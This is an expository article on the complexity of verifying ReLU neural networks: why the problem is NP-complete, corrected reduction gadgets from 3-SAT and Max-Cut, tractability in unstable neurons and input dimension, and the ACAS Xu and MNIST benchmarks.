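# The computational complexity of verifying neural networks, and verification on small clusters of inputs

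## What verifying a neural network means

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network never produces a forbidden output on any input in a given set, or finding an input on which it does. For example, an engineer might want to prove that a network steering a drone never reports "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is near and on a collision course. Engineers check ordinary software with code reviews, modular design and proofs by hand. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that none of these methods applies to a network, whose behaviour is determined by thousands or millions of numbers set during training.

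Since 2020 researchers have compared their verification programs in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 3,618 problems, with networks of a few hundred to 138 million parameters. They still call neural network verification an open problem.

### Networks and queries

The networks in question are feedforward: numbers enter at one end, pass through layers of neurons and come out at the other end, with no loops. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by weights, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function in this field is the ReLU, max(0, x). A neuron with a positive sum passes it on unchanged and is active; otherwise it outputs 0 and is inactive.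 Hidden layer i therefore computes

v_i = max(0, W_i v_(i−1) + b_i)

entry by entry, where W_i is the layer's table of weights and b_i its list of biases. Training fixes these numbers, and a verifier treats them as constants. The output layer usually forms weighted sums without a ReLU. In a classifier each output belongs to one label, its value is that label's score, and the network chooses the label with the highest score (in some systems, the lowest).

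Without the ReLUs, the layers would combine into one linear function. Any question about the outputs would then be a linear program, the problem of satisfying a set of linear inequalities, and computers solve even very large linear programs quickly. Verification is hard only because each ReLU puts a kink in the function.

A query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a forbidden output, with the region and the output both given by linear inequalities. The verifier must determine whether any input in the region leads to the forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2022) study the problem in this form in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. If such an input exists, the query is *satisfiable* and the input is a counterexample. If none exists, the query is *unsatisfiable* and the region is proved safe. "Satisfiable" is the undesirable result because the user gives the verifier the opposite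 of the property that the network should have.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a verifier of the same name, gives a toy network with one input x, two hidden neurons that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and one output y that adds the two. If the input region is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the forbidden outputs are those between 0.5 and 1, the query is satisfiable, because x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5. If the forbidden outputs are instead 2 or more, the query is unsatisfiable, because y never exceeds 1 in that region.

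For a classifier, the forbidden output is usually a wrong label. A verifier can take the wrong labels one at a time. For the right label l and a wrong label l′, it checks whether any input in the region gives score(l′) ≥ score(l). If this query is unsatisfiable, the network never assigns l′ in the region, a guarantee called targeted robustness. For a classifier with ten labels, ruling out every wrong label takes nine such queries.

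Someone still has to write the specification, and for many tasks nobody can. An aviation expert can turn "near, and approaching from the left" into inequalities on distance and angle. No one can write inequalities on the brightness of pixels that pick out exactly the pictures of a seven. Researchers therefore fall back on a property that makes sense for any classifier, local robustness. A network N is locally robust at a point x₀, with radius δ, if every input x satisfies

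‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀).

A network N is locally robust at a point x₀ if every input within distance δ of x₀ receives the same label as x₀. If distance means the largest change in any single coordinate (the L∞ norm), the region is a box. If it means the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the region is a ball with flat faces. Linear inequalities can describe both regions, but not the round ball given by Euclidean distance. The definition does not require N(x₀) to be correct. A network that labels a picture of a seven as a one, and does the same for every picture within distance δ, is locally robust at that picture.

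### Testing, attack search and verifiers

The obvious way to look for errors is to run the network on many inputs. Earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and an error can lie between any two tested points.

Attack search is a guided form of testing. The program starts from an input that the network labels correctly and changes it little by little, usually along the gradient of the scores, to favour a wrong label without leaving the region. Such attacks are fast and have found errors in many good classifiers. However, *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) stresses that a failed attack does not guarantee that the region is safe. For one set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026, the designers planted counterexamples that standard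 attacks have trouble finding, in order to catch any verifier that wrongly declares those regions safe.

A verifier analyzes the whole region at once. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) identifies interval arithmetic as the way to do this with the least computation. This method computes a range for every neuron in the first layer, uses those ranges to compute ranges for the next layer, and continues to the output. In the toy network, suppose the region is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and outputs of 1.5 or more are forbidden. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that their sum lies between 0 and 2. That range includes 1.5, so the method must return "unknown", even though y never exceeds 1. The ranges don't record that the two neurons are never positive together. A verifier that can return "unknown" in this way is called incomplete, but when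 it returns "unsatisfiable", it has proved that no input in the region produces a forbidden output.

A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. On the toy query, it could check x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 separately. In each half, one of the neurons is always 0, the range of the output shrinks to between 0 and 1, and the region is safe. But every ReLU may need to be split this way, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. According to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), complete methods give exact answers but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, while incomplete methods are fast but give loose bounds.

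The condition "given enough time" matters in practice. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, left 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries about image classifiers unanswered, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Working tools tend to combine the methods. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain entry in the same competition, first runs an attack, then tries to prove the region safe with incomplete bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither succeeds. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown" or a timeout, and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

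### P, NP and coNP

Complexity theory measures a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the problem's size, which here is the number of digits needed to write down the network and the inequalities. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Deciding whether a linear program has a solution is in P.

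The class NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026), gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed list by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

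A verification query also has a certificate for "satisfiable", namely the counterexample. Checking it means running the network once and looking at the output, and the organisers of VNN-COMP do this for every counterexample that a tool submits. When two tools disagree about a query, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to prove it, since it can do so by producing the input. An input is a list of real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, so a counterexample is not always a short certificate. But Sälzer and Lange proved that whenever a counterexample exists, there is also one whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the query.

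Some problems in NP are NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. The problem of the 300 friends is NP-complete when the size of the group can vary, and so is verification, even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

The opposite question is whether the region is safe. A "no" has a short certificate, again the counterexample. A "yes" is a statement about infinitely many inputs, so no single input can prove it. Problems whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class coNP. Some safe regions do have short proofs, as the toy network shows. Whether all of them do is an open question, and a positive answer would make NP and coNP the same class, which few specialists expect. Papers differ on which of the two questions they call verification. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU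 Neural Networks* (2024) treats verification as deciding whether the network maps the whole region into the allowed outputs, so it calls the problem coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result, because a method that answers either question also answers the other.

When computer scientists call verification intractable, they mean that no method solves every query in polynomial time unless P = NP. Whether P = NP was still an open question at the beginning of December 2026. In a post, Fortnow ranks it as the biggest open problem in mathematics and predicts that P and NP are different, but that a proof is more than a lifetime away. He also warns that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers work perfectly well on the problems people care about. Intractability concerns the worst case, so it does not determine how hard a query is when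 the network comes from ordinary training and the region is small.

### ACAS Xu and MNIST

Much of the evidence on that point comes from two test beds. One is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, from a family that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing. It has seven inputs: the distance and angle to the intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system was originally a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to replace it, one for each pairing of a time value with a previous advisory. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

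Each of the 45 networks takes the remaining five quantities as inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The chosen advisory is the one with the lowest score, so a robustness query reverses the usual inequalities. Each network has 6 hidden layers and 300 ReLUs in total. Gopinath and colleagues give 8 hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in each, which looks like a mistake. Katz and colleagues count 8 layers only by including the input and output layers, and both they and the organisers of VNN-COMP give 300 as the total number of ReLUs. The networks are tiny by present standards but are still used as a benchmark, and they supplied 186 of the queries in the 2026 competition.

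MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Each image is a list of 784 pixel brightness values, labeled with a digit from 0 to 9. Unlike ACAS Xu, MNIST doesn't come with a network, so the number of layers and ReLUs varies between experiments. It also has 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu.

### The claim about clusters

Local robustness requires the user to choose the points and the radius, and Katz and colleagues saw drawbacks in both choices. A proof at one point may not hold at unchecked points, and a radius that suits inputs far from the boundary between labels is too large for inputs near it. They also considered global robustness, which compares every pair of nearby inputs in a large domain, but checking it requires two copies of the network in one query. At the time, their verifier could check global robustness only for networks with a few dozen neurons,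 compared with several hundred for local robustness.

The DeepSafe project of Gopinath and colleagues proposed using labelled data to choose which regions to verify and which label to expect in each. A program groups nearby points that share a label into clusters and draws a ball around the centre of each cluster. A verifier then checks whether the network gives that label to everything in the ball. Gopinath and colleagues recommend this partly as a response to NP-completeness. They argue that because each query covers only a small region, many activation functions behave linearly on it, which makes verification "more feasible". The queries are also independent, so separate machines can verify different clusters at the same time, "increasing scalability even further". The claim that each query is easier and the claim that all the answers arrive sooner need separate evidence, because running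 queries in parallel does not reduce the total work.

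## Proofs that verification is NP-complete

The theorem that verification is NP-complete comes from an appendix to *Reluplex*, by Katz and colleagues, and helped to motivate DeepSafe's clusters. The proof must show that verification is in NP, which requires a short certificate for every satisfiable query, and that it is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP.

Sälzer and Lange found a gap in the membership half and an error in the hardness half, but saw no reason to doubt the theorem. They repaired both and then proved that verification is hard even for much simpler networks than the original ones.

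### Membership in NP

Katz and colleagues used the counterexample as the certificate, but they did not show that a short one must exist. Even a fraction can have a numerator and denominator billions of digits long, and their proof did not rule out a small network whose only counterexamples contain such numbers.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, avoided the difficulty by choosing a different certificate. Theirs is a list with one entry per ReLU, "active" or "inactive", so a network with 300 ReLUs needs 300 bits. Given the list, the kinks disappear. If a ReLU has weighted sum s and output v, the checker replaces it with two linear conditions:

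- active: s ≥ 0 and v = s
- inactive: s ≤ 0 and v = 0

The checker adds the equations for any neurons without a ReLU and the inequalities for the region and the forbidden output. The result is a linear program with one variable for each input and each neuron. Its size is proportional to that of the query, and it can be solved in polynomial time. Any solution contains a counterexample, because every neuron in it has the value that the network would compute. Conversely, running the network on a counterexample shows which ReLUs are active, and a ReLU whose input sum is exactly 0 can be listed as either active or inactive. A suitable list therefore exists whenever the query is satisfiable.

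The toy network from *Reluplex*, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), illustrates the procedure. Let the region be 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and let the forbidden outputs run from 0.5 to 1. If the list marks the first ReLU as active and the second as inactive, the conditions reduce to x ≥ 0 and y = x, and x = 0.5 is a solution. If the list marks both as active, the conditions require x ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0. This leaves only x = 0 and y = 0, which is outside the forbidden range, so the linear program has no solution. Because another list may still have a solution, a verifier using only this procedure would have to rule out every list to conclude that a region is safe.

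In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) writes the same translation as a logical formula. Each ReLU becomes a statement of the form "the sum is at most 0 and the output is 0, or the sum is positive and the output equals the sum". The rest of the formula joins linear conditions with "and", so the only choices are in these "or"s. Sälzer and Lange conclude from this that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit k, a verifier can try all 2ᵏ combinations of choices in time polynomial in everything else. With k = 10, it solves at most 1,024 linear programs, however many inputs and other neurons the network has.

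In the 2022 version of their work, Sälzer and Lange also supplied the bound that the original argument lacked. They used the standard fact that if a linear program has rational coefficients and an optimal solution, then it has an optimal solution whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Roughly, this is because an optimum can lie at a corner, where enough of the inequalities hold as equations to determine all the variables, and solving linear equations produces fractions of only polynomial length. For a satisfiable query, the correct list of active and inactive ReLUs gives a linear program of this kind, so the query has a short counterexample and the certificate that Katz and colleagues chose works.

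The argument also works for any piecewise-linear activation function, because the certificate can record which piece each neuron is on. Specifications can also contain "or", because the certificate can record which alternative holds. A user could therefore ask about all nine wrong labels of a digit classifier in one query, and the problem would still be in NP.

Sälzer and Lange considered another proof, which encodes each ReLU with an integer variable that switches it between active and inactive. Programs that mix integer variables with ordinary ones are also in NP. However, the encoding needs a limit on how large each weighted sum can become, and in general such limits exist only if the region restricts every input, which the proof by linear programs doesn't require.

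### Translating a formula into a network

To prove hardness, Katz and colleagues started from 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas that computer scientists have known to be NP-complete since the early 1970s. A formula contains variables, each of which is either true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins three literals with "or", and the formula joins its clauses with "and". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

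(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃)

Making X₁ and X₂ true and the other two false satisfies all three clauses.

A reduction from 3-SAT turns any 3-SAT formula, in polynomial time, into a verification query that is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. A polynomial-time verifier could then be used to solve 3-SAT, and therefore every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

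Katz and colleagues gave the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and assembled the rest from small pieces called gadgets. Three of them imitate the logical operations:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(a, b, c) = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)
- and(y₁, …, yₘ) = y₁ + … + yₘ

Only the "or" gadget needs a ReLU. If all three literals are 0, the ReLU outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one literal is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs 1. A plain sum of the literals would output 2 or 3 when more than one is true, so a clause with several true literals could make up for a clause with none. The "and" gadget adds the results of the m clauses. The total is m only if every clause is true, so the query is whether the network can output m.

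This works as long as every input is 0 or 1. Linear inequalities cannot impose that condition, because any region they describe that contains 0 and 1 also contains every number in between. Those numbers would break the reduction. If every input is ½, each literal is ½ whether or not it is negated, so any three literals add up to 1½ and every "or" gadget outputs 1. The network would then output m for every formula, even one that no assignment satisfies.

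### The error in the fourth gadget

Katz and colleagues saw the problem and added a gadget to each input to check that it was close to 0 or 1. They chose a small number ε, computed

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They stated that an input between 0 and 1 passes this check only if it lies within ε of 0 or within ε of 1. That is false. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, both terms are 0, the result is 0, and the input passes. In fact every input between 0 and 1 passes whenever ε is at most ½, as Sälzer and Lange point out. The gadget outputs its largest value, ε, at 0 and at 1, and smaller values elsewhere, so an upper limit of ε excludes nothing. The input with ½ everywhere gets through, and the reduction as printed turns every formula into a satisfiable query.

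Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

bool(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½

and required the result to be exactly 0. The two ReLUs together compute the distance of x from ½, and that distance is ½ only at 0 and at 1.

| Input x | Original gadget with ε = 0.1 (passes from 0 to 0.1) | Corrected gadget (passes only at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1, passes | 0, passes |
| 0.05 | 0.05, passes | −0.05, fails |
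| 0.2 | 0, passes | −0.2, fails |
| 0.5 | 0, passes | −0.5, fails |
| 1 | 0.1, passes | 0, passes |

The corrected gadget also rejects inputs below 0 and above 1, so the query no longer needs to limit the inputs. Katz and colleagues later made their own repair, which kept the original formula but required its result to be between ε/2 and ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, an input must lie within 0.05 of 0 or 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, this version still lacked the bound on the length of the counterexample.

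Sälzer and Lange found a similar mistake in a 2018 hardness proof by Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, which treated every negative number as "false". Under that rule, −3 and −1 both represent false, but adding 2 to each gives −1, which is still false, and 1, which is not. In both proofs, the difficulty came from using numbers that can vary continuously to represent true and false.

The "not" and "and" gadgets contain neurons without a ReLU, so one could object that the proof doesn't cover most networks in this field, whose hidden layers consist entirely of ReLUs. Sälzer and Lange answered this objection by replacing each such neuron with two ReLUs, since any number t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t). Verification is therefore NP-hard even for networks whose hidden neurons are all ReLUs. Bollig uses the same identity in a small network that computes the larger of two inputs as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂,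 carrying x₂ through the hidden layer as max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂).

### A worked example with one hidden layer

The gadgets so far take up several layers. Sälzer and Lange compressed them into one hidden layer by turning the clauses into penalties. Each clause gets a single ReLU that computes max(0, 1 − the sum of its literals). For inputs of 0 and 1, this penalty is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. The "not" gadget needs no neuron of its own, because replacing x with 1 − x only changes a weight and a bias. The example formula has these three penalties:

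p₁ = max(0, 1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂)

p₂ = max(0, x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)

p₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

Two more ReLUs for each input, max(0, ½ − x) and max(0, x − ½), add up to its distance from ½. The output y is the sum of the four distances minus the three penalties. The network has 4 inputs and 2·4 + 3 = 11 ReLUs. In general, a formula with n variables and m clauses needs 2n + m ReLUs.

The region is the box where every input lies between 0 and 1, and the query is whether y can equal 2. Each of the four distances is at most ½ in this box, so their sum is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if every input is 0 or 1. The penalties are never negative, so subtracting them cannot raise y. An output of 2 therefore requires every input to be 0 or 1 and every penalty to be 0, which means that the inputs form an assignment that satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives an output of 2.

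| Input (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) | Sum of distances from ½ | Penalties p₁, p₂, p₃ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0.4) | 1.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The input (0, 1, 1, 0) is the satisfying assignment given earlier, and a verifier would count it as a counterexample. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the first clause is false, which gives a penalty of 1. At ½ everywhere, the input for which the original proof failed, no clause gives a penalty, but the output is 0 because all four distances are 0. Of the 16 corners of the box, ten give an output of 2 and six give an output of 1. If the formula had no satisfying assignment, the output y would be below 2 throughout the box, and a complete verifier would have to prove this.

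Such a query becomes a local robustness query, the kind people run on classifiers, if we add a second output that is always 2 and treat the two outputs as the scores of two labels. At the centre of the box, where every input is ½, y is 0, so the constant output has the higher score. The box contains exactly the inputs within L∞ distance ½ of that centre. If a tie counts as a violation, the network is locally robust at the centre with radius ½ exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Verification therefore remains hard in the worst case even when it is restricted to local robustness.

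### How simple a hard network can be

The network with one hidden layer and one output also has a simple specification, because each inequality limits a single input or the output. But each of its clause neurons takes three inputs, and its output neuron is connected to every ReLU. Sälzer and Lange then found that several limits on connections or weights do not make verification easy.

For instance, every ReLU can be limited to one input value. The network then has no "or" gadgets. It outputs the sum of each clause's literals, and the specification requires each sum to be at least 1. The only ReLUs left are those that check whether an input is 0 or 1. The proof in the 2022 version needs a small correction, because it adds all the checks into one output and puts no limits on the inputs. An input of 1.5 gives a check value of 0.5 and an input of 0.5 gives −0.5, so the two cancel. Limiting every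 input to between 0 and 1 fixes this. So does giving each check its own output, as in the 2021 version.

That construction still has neurons without a ReLU that read three values. If every neuron must be a ReLU and may read at most two, the "or" gadget can handle its literals in stages:

or′(a, b, c) = max(0, 1 − max(0, max(0, 1 − a − b) − c))

The innermost ReLU outputs 1 only if a and b are both 0, the next one outputs 1 only if c is also 0, and the outermost one reverses the result. The construction must also avoid the long sum in the "and" gadget. The network can add the clause results two at a time over several layers, or give each result its own output.

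A sceptic might also object that the weights in these proofs, such as −1, ½ and 1, are too special to occur in practice. Sälzer and Lange therefore proved hardness for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, where c and d can be any positive fractions. The trick is to change the numbers that stand for true and false. True becomes 1/c and false becomes −d/c², and the gadget

d − c·max(0, −cx) − c·max(0, dx)

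is 0 at exactly those two values. With c = 2 and d = 3, for example, true is ½ and false is −¾. Each variable gets two inputs, one the negative of the other, so that the network can read the variable or its negation without any further weights.

A weight of 0 means two neurons have no connection, so a network that needs many zeros differs from a fully connected one. Sälzer and Lange removed the zeros by giving both inputs of a pair the same weight, so that their contributions cancel. The resulting network uses only the values −c and c, but the specification must now include equations that link one input to another, so the region is no longer a box.

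| What the proof restricts | What it leaves free |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, one output | Number of inputs and ReLUs; number of values each neuron reads |
| One value read by each ReLU | Neurons without a ReLU; number of outputs |
| ReLUs only, at most two values read by each | Number of layers or outputs |
| Weights and biases of −c, 0 and d only | Number of inputs and outputs; six hidden layers, some neurons without a ReLU |
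| Weights and biases of −c and c only | As above, and inequalities that involve several inputs |

Hardness under each restriction does not imply hardness under all of them together. In 2021 Sälzer and Lange left open whether networks with one hidden layer remain hard if each ReLU reads at most two values. A construction in Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, answers this question. It starts from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. The network has one input per point, between 0 and 1, and two ReLUs for each edge:

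max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) + max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ)

For each edge, two ReLUs together compute the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ, and the output is the sum of these distances over all edges. The output is convex in each input, so any input can be moved to at least one of its limits, 0 or 1, without lowering the output. The maximum therefore occurs with every input at 0 or 1, where the output is the number of edges between the vertices set to 0 and those set to 1. For a triangle, the network has six ReLUs and its maximum output is 2.

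Deciding whether some division has at least k edges between the groups is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether this network can output k or more. The network has one hidden layer and one output, each ReLU reads two inputs, all weights are −1, 0 or 1, and all biases are 0. The network needs no gadget to check that the inputs are 0 or 1. Soltanalian notes that *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* contains a closely related construction.

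The number of inputs to these networks grows with the formula or the graph. This matters because *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. The layers also become wider as the formula grows, since the reductions from 3-SAT use one neuron per variable, as *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) observes.

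### Worst-case proofs and trained networks

Sälzer and Lange conclude that networks in practical use easily meet the conditions for hardness, and that nobody is likely to find a useful class of networks with polynomial-time verification. This is a strong argument for classes defined by architecture, because few layers, sparse connections or simple weights do not guarantee fast verification, and any larger class that contains the hard networks is at least as hard. But trained networks are only some of the networks with a given architecture. The proofs construct their hard networks from formulas and graphs, without training, and nobody has shown that training on pictures or aircraft encounters tends to produce such networks.

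Even the reductions produce some easy queries, such as the one about the 11-ReLU network, which can be settled by checking 16 corners. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) also acknowledges that some instances may be easy despite its worst-case results. It contrasts those results with a theorem of Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir about backdoors, which are hidden flaws planted deliberately in a network. They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a person can plant a backdoor so that no efficient method can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Their theorem concerns the typical output of a specific procedure. A comparable theorem about verification would have to establish that ordinary training usually produces networks on which every fast verifier fails. Neither Katz and colleagues nor Sälzer and Lange tried to prove that.

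The hard networks depend on precise alignments that training is unlikely to produce. In the worked example, eight ReLUs switch at exactly ½ and the output must reach exactly 2. But Soltanalian proved, under a standard assumption, that small random changes to every weight and bias do not make exact verification easy for all networks, so the lack of such alignments can't by itself explain why trained networks are easier. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not predict how long a verifier takes on networks trained on a particular kind of data. The theorem also does not rule out fast methods when few neurons are unstable, meaning that the computed bounds do not show them to be always active or always inactive on the region, or when training leaves a wide margin between the right label and the others.

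Katz and colleagues similarly took their theorem to imply poor performance in the worst case, but in their experiments the solver could ignore or discard many of the ReLUs, which cut the search by a factor of ten or more. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), scaling becomes a challenge at a few million neurons. Trying every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would become infeasible at far fewer neurons, so a complete verifier that settles queries on networks with hundreds of ReLUs must rule out nearly all combinations without trying each one.

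## Proofs about which quantities drive the cost

The NP-completeness proofs allow the numbers of inputs, neurons, layers and digits in the weights to grow. Real queries are usually more restricted. An ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, and a robustness query covers only the neighbourhood of one point. Researchers have therefore asked which quantities must stay small for verification to become easy. They have proved that it becomes easy when few neurons are unstable and, to a limited extent, when there are few inputs, but narrow layers mostly don't make it easy. DeepSafe's clusters rely on the region being small, which does not by itself guarantee that verification is easy.

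### Few unstable neurons

For a network with k ReLUs, the method of Sälzer and Lange solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs, one for each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. The same bound holds if k counts only the unstable neurons. A stable neuron outputs its weighted sum everywhere in the input region or 0 everywhere in it, so it is linear there and the method doesn't need to try both states.

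If each linear program takes a millisecond, trying every list takes about 17 minutes for 20 unstable neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. The total number of neurons matters much less, because it affects only the time each linear program takes, which grows polynomially. Interval arithmetic finds stable neurons quickly because it passes through the network only once, but it may miss some, and each one it misses counts towards k.

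A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·Nᶜ, where N is the size of the query, f is any function, and c is a constant that does not depend on k. Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of unstable neurons, with f(k) = 2ᵏ. It therefore takes polynomial time whenever k grows no faster than the logarithm of N.

Probably no method can get by with far fewer than 2ᵏ linear programs on every query. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any exponent that grows more slowly than n, such as √n. The hypothesis also implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time 2^o(n + m). The network with one hidden layer that encodes such a formula has 2n + m ReLUs, so a verifier that always finished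 in time 2^√k, times a polynomial, would refute the hypothesis. A good solver can still do far better than 2ᵏ on particular queries.

### Few inputs

Many of the 2ᵏ lists are impossible. For example, in a network with one input x and the two ReLUs max(0, x − 0.2) and max(0, x − 0.6), no input makes the second active and the first inactive, because any x above 0.6 is also above 0.2. Only three of the four lists can occur, one for each interval formed by dividing the line at 0.2 and 0.6.

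The same happens with more inputs. A ReLU in the first hidden layer switches where its weighted sum is 0. With two inputs that is a line, and with d inputs it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with d − 1 dimensions. The hyperplanes of n ReLUs cut the input space into pieces, and the layer is linear inside each piece because no ReLU switches there. Ten lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, while ten ReLUs have 1,024 possible lists of on/off states. For a fixed d, the number of pieces grows no faster than nᵈ.

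Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, turn this count into a complete verifier for any number of hidden layers. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It cuts the input space along the hyperplanes of the first hidden layer and records the linear function that the layer computes on each piece.
2. Within each piece, the sums of the next layer are again linear functions of the inputs, so that layer's ReLUs switch on hyperplanes too. The algorithm cuts the piece along them, and does the same for every later layer.
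3. On each final piece the whole network is linear. One linear program for each inequality on the output then determines whether the piece contains a violation.

Each hidden layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most about nᵈ, where n is now the number of neurons in a layer. With h hidden layers, there are at most about n^(hd) final pieces, called linear regions, and the running time is n^(hd) times a polynomial in N. (Froese and colleagues also count the output layer, so their exponent for ℓ layers is (ℓ − 1)d.) If h and d are both bounded, verification takes polynomial time, however wide the layers are.

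The exponent still makes this slow. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty hyperplanes cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, so the six layers can produce up to about 2 × 10³⁸ linear regions. This is far less than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, but still too many for any computer to list. The bound doesn't help for an MNIST classifier, because once a layer has at least as many inputs as ReLUs, hyperplanes in general position produce every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. For example, 100 ReLUs that read 784 pixels can divide the input space into 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

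If the region fixes some inputs at constant values, the verifier can substitute those values, so d counts only the inputs that vary. A query that lets only three pixels of an MNIST image change has d = 3. A ball around a cluster centre gives no such reduction when every input can vary within it.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* shows that when the number of inputs is fixed, enumeration takes polynomial time for two-level lattice networks, as it does for networks with one hidden layer. A two-level lattice network computes a set of linear functions, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of these minimums. M linear functions form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and the two functions in each pair are equal on one hyperplane. These hyperplanes divide the input space into pieces. Within each piece, the order of the M functions stays the same,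 so the network outputs the same linear function throughout. Lattice networks can represent any function that a ReLU network computes, but converting a deep network into a lattice may require exponentially more neurons. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the lattice may therefore still take exponential time in the size of the original network.

All these algorithms have d in the exponent of n. A fixed exponent and a separate factor that depends on d would be much better. For example, with n = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ·n² is about a billion, while nᵈ is 10³⁰. An algorithm with a fixed exponent would make verification fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs, and whether one exists was an open problem in 2025. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists, even for networks with one hidden layer.

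Froese and colleagues need a different reduction for their proof, because the networks built from 3-SAT have one input per variable. To show that networks with few inputs are hard to verify, they must make each input encode much more than one true-or-false choice. They start from a version of the mutual-friends problem in which a company has k departments, and we must choose one person from each so that everyone chosen knows everyone else. The network has one input per department, and its value selects the person.

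Suppose there are three departments with two people each. The reduction assigns them the numbers 1 and 2, 4 and 8, and 13 and 21. No two pairs of these numbers have the same sum, so a sum identifies a pair. For each person, three ReLUs create a narrow spike that is 1 when the department's input equals that person's number and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8. For each pair of acquaintances from different departments, three more ReLUs create a spike that is 1 when the sum of the two departments' inputs equals the sum of the pair's numbers and falls to 0 at a distance of 1/4.

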